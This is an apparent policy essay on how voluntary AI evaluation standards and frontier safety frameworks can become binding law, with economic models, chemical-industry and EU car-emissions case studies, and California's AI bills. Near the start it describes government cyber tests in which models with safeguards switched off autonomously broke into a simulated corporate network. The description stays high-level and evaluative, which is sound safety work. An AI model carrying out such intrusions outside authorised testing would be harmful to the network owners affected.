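# Voluntary adoption of AI evaluation standards as a route to binding regulation

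## What evaluation standards are and how a voluntary one becomes binding

An AI evaluation standard is a written rule for testing an AI model or the company that develops it. It specifies who does the testing, what access the testers get and how they report their findings. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta), began adopting such rules in 2023, when no law required them to. Statutes in the United States and the European Union now include parts of that voluntary practice. Other parts are still promises, which a company can change when it likes. The order of events alone does not establish whether the early promises helped bring about the statutes.

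### One test, step by step

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give a model to measure something about it. This is roughly the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. Many evaluations measure ordinary skills such as coding, while dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm or help someone do it.

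The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release, published an evaluation in December 2026. The institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into and work through on its own. Its hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak spot deliberately left for the model to find.

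Over four days in November, the AI Security Institute ran OpenAI's unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra against the network twelve times. The model got a high-level goal and no human help. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make it refuse to help with hacking, so the runs measured what the model can do rather than what a customer could get out of it. Astra solved the network in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

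OpenAI's own safety policy has a top tier of cyber risk, "Critical", and one criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed Astra in this tier and released it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. The institute said its results supported the rating.

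### What a standard adds

The testers had to make many choices before that test produced a number, and many of those choices could have changed the result. Some of the test conditions were accidental. A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, much as if an intruder already had a foothold. No security team was monitoring the network, so nobody was there to remove a model from it.

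Test results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. In April 2026 the institute had set Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview an easier range, a 32-step attack that would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, each capped at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that performance was still improving at the cap. A tester who allowed a tenth as many tokens could have honestly reported a weaker model.

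A standard takes some of these choices away from whoever runs the test. Under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science guide, evaluators write down a precise definition of what they are measuring before they measure it. The definition matters because a model that answers graduate-level biology questions may or may not help a novice to make a pathogen. Finding out takes a human uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have, for example, only an internet search. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found uplift testing in only two of the documents it covered.

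Standards need a rule for when testing happens because developers keep changing their products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The developer usually does the testing. Of the 136 provisions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 90 rely on self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the instrument offers a choice.

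Outside evaluators who are given access tend to work on the developer's terms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) says that frontier companies largely control what outsiders assess, who does the assessment, who pays for it and what the public can read. It also cites reports of restricted access and of deadlines too short for evaluators to reach a confident conclusion.

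The most detailed drafting so far is on reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for how developers report their chemical and biological tests, intended to let a third party tell whether a report contains enough detail to assess. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), makes maximum transparency the default so that other evaluators can repeat the work where feasible. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that evaluators would still withhold details that could help someone misuse a model.

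As recently as November 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) reported that no standards existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of general-purpose AI evaluations. The 2026 international guide fills part of this gap, but it covers only automated evaluations, mostly question sets that software can grade. It leaves out tests of AI agents working through long tasks with tools, such as Zero Energy.

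An audit is broader than an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Zero Energy showed what a model could do with its safeguards off. An auditor would also want to know whether the safeguards OpenAI described were in place at launch, who signed off on them, and whether the company had followed its own policy. The confidence an audit can give depends on its depth, and there are proposals for grading that depth.

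### Who writes the rule

People use "voluntary standard" for at least four sorts of document, and they differ mainly in who can change the text.

A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure, in which an internal team assesses the model's capabilities and then whether the mitigations are good enough. OpenAI's "Critical" tier comes from its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

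A company writes its own framework and can revise it. According to the versions listed in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Anthropic's framework had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and Meta had revised and renamed its own by October. The wording can also be so loose that a promise would be hard to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to work with third parties on testing its safeguards, which applies if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and if good outside testing is available. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credits the laboratories with investing more in safety infrastructure than any law required, but objects that they revise their commitments unilaterally, under pressure from rivals who can save money by doing less.

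A company that formally agrees to a pledge, code or other voluntary standard is a signatory. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including one to make sure that products are safe before public release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. A second White House pledge followed in September 2026. Neither pledge is a contract, and a signatory that breaks one risks mostly embarrassment.

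A code attached to a law may read like any other voluntary code, but it has a stronger legal basis. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest risks to evaluate them under standardised protocols. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way of meeting such duties. Among other things, signatories have to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results hold outside test conditions. A developer that declines to sign the code is still bound by the Act and has to show some other way that it complies.

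Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, where national delegations negotiate a text that any company may follow. The negotiation is slow, and no single government controls the outcome. NIST, the US standards agency, has proposed writing the first draft of a standard on AI testing and handing it to such a body, after which NIST expects to have no more influence than a typical contributor. It does not expect the draft to prescribe particular test methods, because these are changing too fast.

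### Seven routes to legal force

None of these documents starts out binding on a company that ignores it. They can become binding in several ways, most of which are older than the AI industry.

The most direct way to make a voluntary standard binding is codification, in which legislators write its content into a statute. In 1977 the minister Leon Sullivan drew up fair-employment principles for American companies in South Africa to sign, and in 1986 Congress put a similar code of conduct into the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act. In AI, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, all subjects that developers had already taken up voluntarily.

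Legislators can also make a standard binding by citing it in law instead of copying its text. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, drafts and publishes the National Electrical Code, and states and cities give it legal force by adopting it by name and setting penalties for violations.

A safe harbour rewards compliance with legal protection instead of penalising non-compliance. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework has a defence if customers sue it over a data breach. Connecticut has a milder version for AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies whose systems pass an approved outside assessment can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

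Courts can give weight to a voluntary standard without legislation. A negligence case turns on the standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable actor. Published industry practice is evidence of that level. If someone falls from a ladder and sues the manufacturer, either side may cite the industry's ladder standard as evidence, whether or not the manufacturer ever agreed to follow it. Brundage and colleagues expect AI audits to let companies document reasonable care before anything goes wrong.

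A company's public promise can become enforceable because consumer-protection law forbids deceiving customers. No statute required Snapchat to offer disappearing messages, but in 2014 it settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear.

Large buyers can make a standard a condition of sale. Energy Star began in 1992 as a voluntary label for efficient computers, and the next year President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy machines that met it. Manufacturers then had to meet the standard to sell computers to those agencies, though it remained voluntary for other sales.

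Finally, officials can use powers they already have to pressure companies. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration asked the makers of certain livestock antibiotics to stop selling them as a way to make animals grow faster. The request was voluntary, but the agency could have started proceedings to withdraw its approval of that use, and every company agreed.

These routes cover different companies. A deception case can be brought only against a company that promised something, so a developer can lower its exposure by promising less. A statute applies to developers whether or not they signed up to the standard. Purchasing conditions and safe harbours fall in between, since a company can avoid them by giving up the contract or the legal protection. A standard can therefore gain considerable force without any new AI law and still not bind the developers its supporters most wanted to include.

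### More likely, less likely, or neither

Early adoption of a voluntary standard may make a binding rule more likely, less likely, or have no effect, depending on the case. Brundage and colleagues call early norms on access, evaluation and disclosure a form of "soft law" that shapes what formal oversight can later realistically demand. Early adoption might make a binding rule more likely because legislators can copy a working practice, and companies that already bear the cost may welcome a rule that makes their rivals bear it too.

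Early voluntary adoption might also make legislators less likely to pass a law, an effect called pre-emption by self-regulation. The White House pledge of 2026 looks like a possible example. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to a self-regulatory framework after six companies signed. By contrast, the companies that made the 2023 commitments described them as lasting only until regulation arrived. A pledge can therefore be a stopgap before regulation or a substitute for it, and companies' signatures alone don't show which.

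Or the pledges may have little effect on whether a law passes. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many industries, rigorous outside scrutiny began only after a major disaster. If AI follows the same pattern, a statute passed after a pledge may result from an accident that happened in between, so the order of events is weak evidence that the pledge led to the statute. Better evidence of the pledge's effect would be a company's wording in the text of a statute, a sponsor who dropped a bill once the companies had signed, or a legislature that acted just as quickly where hardly any companies had adopted a standard.

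## How early adopters change the incentives of other firms

A company deciding whether to sign a voluntary standard has to guess what legislators will do if it refuses. The companies that have already signed affect that guess, though not always in the same direction. Economists modelled this decision for polluting companies in the 1990s, and the chemical and car industries have since accumulated records long enough to compare with the models.

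### The cost of signing and the cost of waiting

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, analyse a company that can either cut its pollution voluntarily or wait and risk a law that forces it to. The company takes the voluntary route when

*V* ≤ *p* × *M* + *R*

Here *V* is the cost of complying voluntarily, *M* is the cost of complying with a mandate, *p* is the probability of a mandate if the company refuses, and *R* is the cost of any reputational damage from refusing. *V* is usually smaller than *M*. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, point out that voluntary agreements can give companies more freedom in how they comply and reduce administrative costs. The voluntary standard may also be less strict.

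In an invented example, complying voluntarily costs a company 10, complying with a law would cost it 40, and the company thinks a law has a 0.2 chance of passing. Hardly anyone cares whether it signs, so *R* is zero. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10, so the company refuses. Then several rivals sign. Legislators can now see that the standard is workable, and the signatories have less reason to fight a law, so the company raises its estimate to 0.3. The expected cost of waiting rises to 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is more than 10, so the company signs.

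The company switches from refusing to signing at a probability of 0.25, so its rivals' signatures mattered only because its estimate was already close to that threshold. If the signatures had raised its estimate from 0.05 to 0.15, it would still have refused. Damage to its reputation can also lead the company to sign. At the original probability of 0.2, a reputational cost of 3 raises the cost of refusing to 11, and the company signs even though the political outlook hasn't changed.

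The inequality also limits how demanding a voluntary standard can be when the threat of legislation is weak. At a probability of 0.2 and with no reputational cost, the company will reject any standard that costs it more than 8, however large the harm the standard is meant to prevent.

This arithmetic assumes that signing exempts a company from the law. That makes sense with one polluter and one regulator, who can drop the threat in return for the company's agreement. But a company that is one of many, as in AI, gets no such assurance, because a statute usually applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. Suppose the probability of a law is 0.3 whatever the company does, and that its voluntary spending would count in full towards compliance. Signing then costs 10 now plus a 0.3 chance of paying the other 30, for an expected cost of 19. The expected cost of refusing is still 12. The company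 therefore signs only if refusing would cause reputational damage worth at least 7. At a probability of 0.2 that threshold would have been 8, so the rivals' signatures have lowered it only slightly.

Early adopters should therefore have a strong influence on other companies only where signing benefits those companies. The benefit might be legal protection, or a real chance that one more signature will decide whether a law passes. Governments sometimes provide the benefit directly. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that gave participants less frequent reporting duties, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of their water-discharge permits.

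### Free-riding and the smallest workable group

Signatures can also lower the probability of a law. If legislators look at the signatories and decide that the problem is under control, a holdout might cut its estimate to 0.05. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2, against 10 for signing. The holdout can free-ride, saving 8 while other companies do the work that makes a law unlikely. It would sign only if holding out carried a reputational cost above 8.

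If every company tried to free-ride, none would sign and the threat of a law would return. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) models an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a collective target. The paper finds that some companies have a reason to take part even when others free-ride.

In a simple example, ten identical companies each face a tax of 40 unless their industry meets a target. Meeting the target costs 100 in total, split among the companies that take part. Three companies are willing to do it because paying about 33 each is better than paying the tax, and the other seven then avoid the tax without contributing. None of the three would gain by leaving, because the remaining two would have to pay 50 each and would give up, so all ten would pay the tax. A fourth company would not stay in the group, because it could leave and pay nothing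 while the other three carried on.

If an industry had only three companies, and an agreement would fail if any one of them refused to sign, none of them could free-ride. Frontier AI is a small field, and a developer as prominent as OpenAI or Google DeepMind can reasonably think that its refusal would make an agreement fail. A developer with a small market share doesn't have this reason to sign.

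### How signatures can keep a law away

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can pre-empt a law by regulating themselves, given that getting a law passed takes money and effort. Consumers who want less pollution weigh what a law would gain them against the cost of campaigning for it, so companies can deter a campaign with voluntary restraints. If a law is worth 50 to consumers and a campaign costs 20, they will campaign, because they gain 30 overall. But if companies first make voluntary cuts worth 31, a law would add only 19, which is less than the cost of the campaign. No law passes, and the companies have delivered a little over three-fifths of what it would have required.

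The consumers in this example are slightly better off, with 31 instead of 30, and they would have campaigned if the companies had offered much less. This result depends on consumers knowing what the voluntary cuts are worth. If companies advertise cuts as worth 31 when they are really worth 5, consumers don't campaign and end up worse off. A promise to test an AI model for dangerous capabilities is harder for outsiders to value than a cut in emissions. It is also easier to withdraw than a law, and anyone who wants a law after the withdrawal must then mount the whole campaign.

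Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this using data on releases of toxic chemicals. They treated rising membership in conservation groups as a sign that the threat of regulation was growing, and found that this threat led companies to reduce their releases. This is evidence that companies act voluntarily when they fear a law. It is much weaker evidence that voluntary action then stops laws from passing, which is hard to observe because there is no record of bills that were never written.

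Governments may also turn to voluntary pledges because a law is already politically out of reach. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Most earlier work treated such agreements as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon's model allows for governments that use them because political opposition has already made a tax impossible, in which case the agreement does not displace a law.

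### Why a signatory may want a law

A company that has signed has already paid for part of what a law would require, while its rivals may not have. Innes and Sam note that companies may act voluntarily in the hope of spurring a standard that raises their rivals' costs. Suppose a signatory has already spent 10 and would need another 5 to comply with a law, while a holdout would need 40. If the holdout has to raise its prices or slow down as a result, and the signatory gains 8 in extra business, the law leaves the signatory 3 better off. The company might well have opposed the law before it signed, when it still had the first 10 to spend.

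The calculation works only if the law resembles what the signatory already does, so the signatory has reason to lobby for its own version. Innes and Sam also list deterring tighter rules as a motive. A company can have both motives, in which case it would support a mild law and oppose a strict one. A developer's public support for "regulation" is therefore poor evidence of its position until a bill gives specific numbers.

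### Responsible Care in the US chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry in US polls fell from 30% to 14%. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair the damage alone. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created Responsible Care and made participation a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations have taken on this kind of role only in industries that the public and the government distrust, since companies can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining.

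Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a member but had never done so for noncompliance, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

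Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, names two hazards for voluntary schemes besides free-riding. Adverse selection occurs when the worst performers join because membership hides how bad they are. Moral hazard occurs when companies join and then make less effort than they promised because nobody can tell. King and Lenox describe membership as a possible smoke screen. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code makes the companies look alike and lets each argue after an accident that it was following accepted practice.

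King and Lenox could test this because US plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the EPA since 1987. They compiled records from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. The programme had 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit given its workforce, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below that estimate.

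The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect if firms with more reputation at stake were more likely to join. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking MBA students which names they recognised. Members also had higher emissions than similar companies in the same sector. This is consistent with adverse selection, although members might have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported more carefully.

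In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, largely because that method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They advised caution about saying the programme did harm, but were more confident that it did not speed up members' improvement.

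King and Lenox found that the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and that improvement sped up after the programme began. The speed-up came from non-members, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the early adopters raised *R* in the inequality for other firms. This explanation is plausible, but the data cannot separate the effect of such attention from the effects of other changes after 1990.

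Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, returned to the question with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. To separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins it, one of their methods used the circumstances of a company's other plants. For instance, pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join, but should not by itself change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of ordinary reductions.

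The size of that effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and measured pollution relative to workforce size. It found no reduction on average, and it found increases of 7–9% in air pollution in only some versions of the analysis. None of this work found that the programme reduced members' pollution overall.

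Accidents may be an exception. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents at members' plants than at comparable ones between 1988 and 2001. Its own analysis found no significant difference for 1995 to 2010, so either the benefit was limited to the early years or the rest of the industry caught up. The paper suggests that workplace safety may be in a company's own interest whether or not anyone checks. If so, a voluntary code should work better for risks to the company itself than for risks to others. That would be a problem for voluntary AI standards, because much of the concern about AI is over harm to third parties.

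#### What outside certification changed

The obvious remedy for the programme's weakness was to let outsiders check. The association first tried a review by industry peers, in 1996, but this was not an audit and did not identify breaches of regulations. Members were also supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. Li and colleagues describe how a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this in 1992 by telephoning 192 plants with nine questions. Just over half responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the test in 1998, two years after peer review began, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information that the programme required.

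The association approved compulsory third-party certification in June 2002. Starting in 2005, members had to obtain it and renew it every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically discernible effect on the probability or severity of accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

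In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King takes a more favourable view. He credits the association with changing the programme's leadership, adding verification and designing a way to discipline members. He also cites his work with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members had become more likely to run environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that work appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it offers little evidence of what certification achieved. The before-and-after comparisons are better evidence of that.

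The certifiers checked management systems, so a company could pass with good procedures even if it didn't cut its emissions. This may be why certification made so little difference, though none of the comparisons tested that explanation. An AI audit would have the same weakness if it confirmed only that a developer had a safety framework and followed the procedures in it.

#### Whether the programme led to law

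Regulation of the chemical industry did tighten. The US workplace safety regulator issued a process-safety standard in 1992, three years after Responsible Care began, and Li and colleagues report that by 2002 the association recognised that US regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements. The programme does not deserve credit for this, because Bhopal came before both the code and the standard and is an obvious cause of each. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite Givel, who used the association's previously confidential documents to argue that the programme was a publicity effort meant to stave off regulation. If that was the aim, the programme failed, at least in workplace safety.

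#### How far the chemical case carries over to AI

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the self-regulatory body of US nuclear plant operators. One researcher who studied INPO in detail judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had few members, and government regulation reduced the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the same researcher called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice passed its own assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down.

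There are about as few frontier AI developers as nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies. Their small number should reduce free-riding and make it harder for a firm to hide poor practices behind an industry-wide standard, because journalists and customers can tell OpenAI from Anthropic more easily than they could tell one maker of industrial solvents from another. But competition puts a firm at a greater disadvantage if it does more than its rivals.

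The chemical case applies least well to AI on measurement. King and Lenox could expose weak members because a law already required every large plant to report its emissions in pounds, and they doubted that anyone could repeat the study in most other industries. Outsiders have no comparable data on AI developers. AI's pace of change makes this worse. A three-year certificate may suit a chemical plant, whose emissions often stay flat for years until the owner installs new equipment. For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding, and that a new release or a serious incident trigger a fresh review.

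### The European carmakers' pledge of 1998

In 1996 the governments of the European Union set a goal of cutting the average new car's carbon dioxide emissions from 186 grams per kilometre (g/km) in 1995 to 120 g/km by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted legal limits and objected in principle to a voluntary agreement, but the European Commission negotiated one with the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen.

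Under the terms in the European Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), ACEA promised an average of 140 g/km by 2008, about 70% of the way to the goal. Taxes and fuel-economy labels were to deliver the rest. ACEA wrote that, as long as it kept its commitments, it assumed the pledge would be a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption or carbon dioxide. The Commission said it would consider binding legislation if ACEA did not keep them. The agreement made pre-emption by self-regulation explicit, and it fits Segerson and Miceli's model unusually well because signing did delay binding legislation.

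ACEA was also concerned about its competitors, and one of its stated assumptions was that the effort would not put European manufacturers at a disadvantage. The Commission opened talks with the Japanese and Korean associations, which later promised to reach 140 by 2009. "Raising rivals' costs" may be too strong a term for this, since the Europeans were asking rivals to bear a similar burden, but the incentive is the same, because a company that has accepted a cost wants its competitors to bear it too.

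The pledge had two weaknesses that the models would predict. First, the target was an average for the whole association, with no targets for individual companies. Members agreed only to "make every endeavour" to contribute, so a manufacturer that did little would barely have changed the average and would still have shared fully in the reprieve. Second, the interim check was too easy to pass. The European Commission had said it would review the agreement and consider a law if ACEA missed an indicative range for 2003. According to the Commission, ACEA had already met that range in 2000, so the companies had little reason to fear a law for the next few years.

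The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives the averages that the three associations reached, in g/km, adjusted for a change in the test procedure:

| Association | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European (ACEA) | 169.2 | 162.5 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese (JAMA) | 179.6 | 172.0 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
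| Korean (KAMA) | 184.2 | 178.7 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

ACEA missed its target by about 12 g/km. From 2000 it needed to cut emissions by a little over 3.6 g/km a year, but until 2006 it managed only about 1.6. An anonymous EU official quoted by Just Auto had expected a smaller miss, with a result between 145 and 148 g/km. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers started from higher emissions and came much closer to their own target a year later, although the Commission says the financial crisis helped by changing what people bought in 2009.

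In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose a law. Over the next two years ACEA's average fell by 3.7 g/km a year, more than double the earlier rate. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), a report by Transport & Environment, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, attributes the fuel-saving models that manufacturers introduced in 2008 partly to the coming regulation, but also to record oil prices and to new car taxes based on carbon dioxide. Because these three causes arrived together, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from companies responding to a more likely mandate.

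The binding rule of April 2009 set an average of 130 g/km and corrected the main weakness of the pledge by giving each manufacturer its own obligations. According to the International Energy Agency's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 65% of a manufacturer's new cars had to count towards the target in 2012, rising to 100% from 2015, with a fleet target of 95 g/km from 2020. The law required little at first. The Commission's figures suggest that the industry as a whole had already met the 2012 step in 2009, and the Commission conceded that Europe was unlikely to reach its old goal of 120 g/km by 2012.

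#### Whether the pledge delayed the law or prepared it

The pledge plausibly delayed a law. Parliament asked for binding limits in 1997 and got them in 2009, though they took full effect only in 2015. During those years the industry could point to an agreement that was formally in good standing. But national governments had favoured a negotiated agreement from the start, and no law could pass without their consent. If Lyon's account of politically impossible taxes applies here, the realistic alternative to the pledge in 1998 may have been no action.

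There is also a good case that the pledge helped prepare the law. Transport & Environment, a critic of the carmakers, says that recognition of the pledge's failure was "the inspiration for the legally binding targets that followed". The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) is milder, noting progress towards 140 g/km but saying that the EU would not reach 120 g/km by 2012 without additional measures. The law also kept the pledge's approach of measuring each car in the official test, and by 2009 the EU had years of monitoring data. The European Commission (2009) treated the Regulation as replacing the pledges and no longer needed to track progress towards them.

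Both arguments can be right, because the pledge probably made a law less likely while it seemed to be working and more likely once it had plainly failed. The missed target turned the pledge from a substitute for a law into a precedent for one. The Commission could act on the failure because it had said in writing beforehand that it might.

#### How far the car case carries over to AI

The car industry's collective target failed even though the industry was nearly as concentrated as frontier AI is, with eleven manufacturers named in the pledge. A small group still needs individual obligations. AI pledges are better in this respect because each developer signs for itself and observers can compare signatories.

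The carmakers' timetable would suit AI poorly. They had ten years to meet their target, and the EU then took more than two years to adopt a law after announcing it. A gram of carbon dioxide per kilometre kept the same meaning throughout, but AI tests lose their meaning much sooner, as the gap between OpenAI's older and newer models on Zero Energy showed. A target based on today's tests could be trivial or irrelevant before its deadline, and if legislators waited for a ten-year pledge to fail, the products they meant to regulate would no longer exist.

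Shorter deadlines would help, but only if compliance can be measured. ACEA's promise had a unit, a date and an official test, so by 2006 anyone could see that it was going to fail. A promise to make models safe before release has no agreed point at which it counts as broken, so a developer can fall well short of it without the kind of public failure that led legislators to regulate the carmakers.

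## From company safety frameworks to state laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike a bare pledge, a safety framework can commit a company to act on particular test results, which makes it possible to tell when the company has broken its commitment. Anthropic published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and set security and release measures for each level. Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if it could not have the matching measures ready in time.

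OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government had already asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework before the following summit, in France in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Some signatories missed the deadline, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve published frameworks.

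### SB 1047 and the veto

While the Seoul signatories were drafting, California's legislature was considering a much stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill that succeeded it, describes the earlier bill's requirements. SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Before training began, developers would have needed a safety protocol that included the ability to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance, and a new state board would have set the auditing standards. If a model caused deaths or property damage, the developer could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the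 computing used to train it, or up to 30% for repeat offences.

The ban on risky releases resembled the Seoul promise, except that the attorney general could have sued to enforce it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made some of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

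Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He also pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) was developing. Because this guidance was voluntary, the veto is modest evidence that self-regulation can pre-empt binding rules, although Newsom cited the work of government bodies, not the companies' frameworks.

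Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025 and favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener wrote part of the group's advice into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

### The three statutes compared

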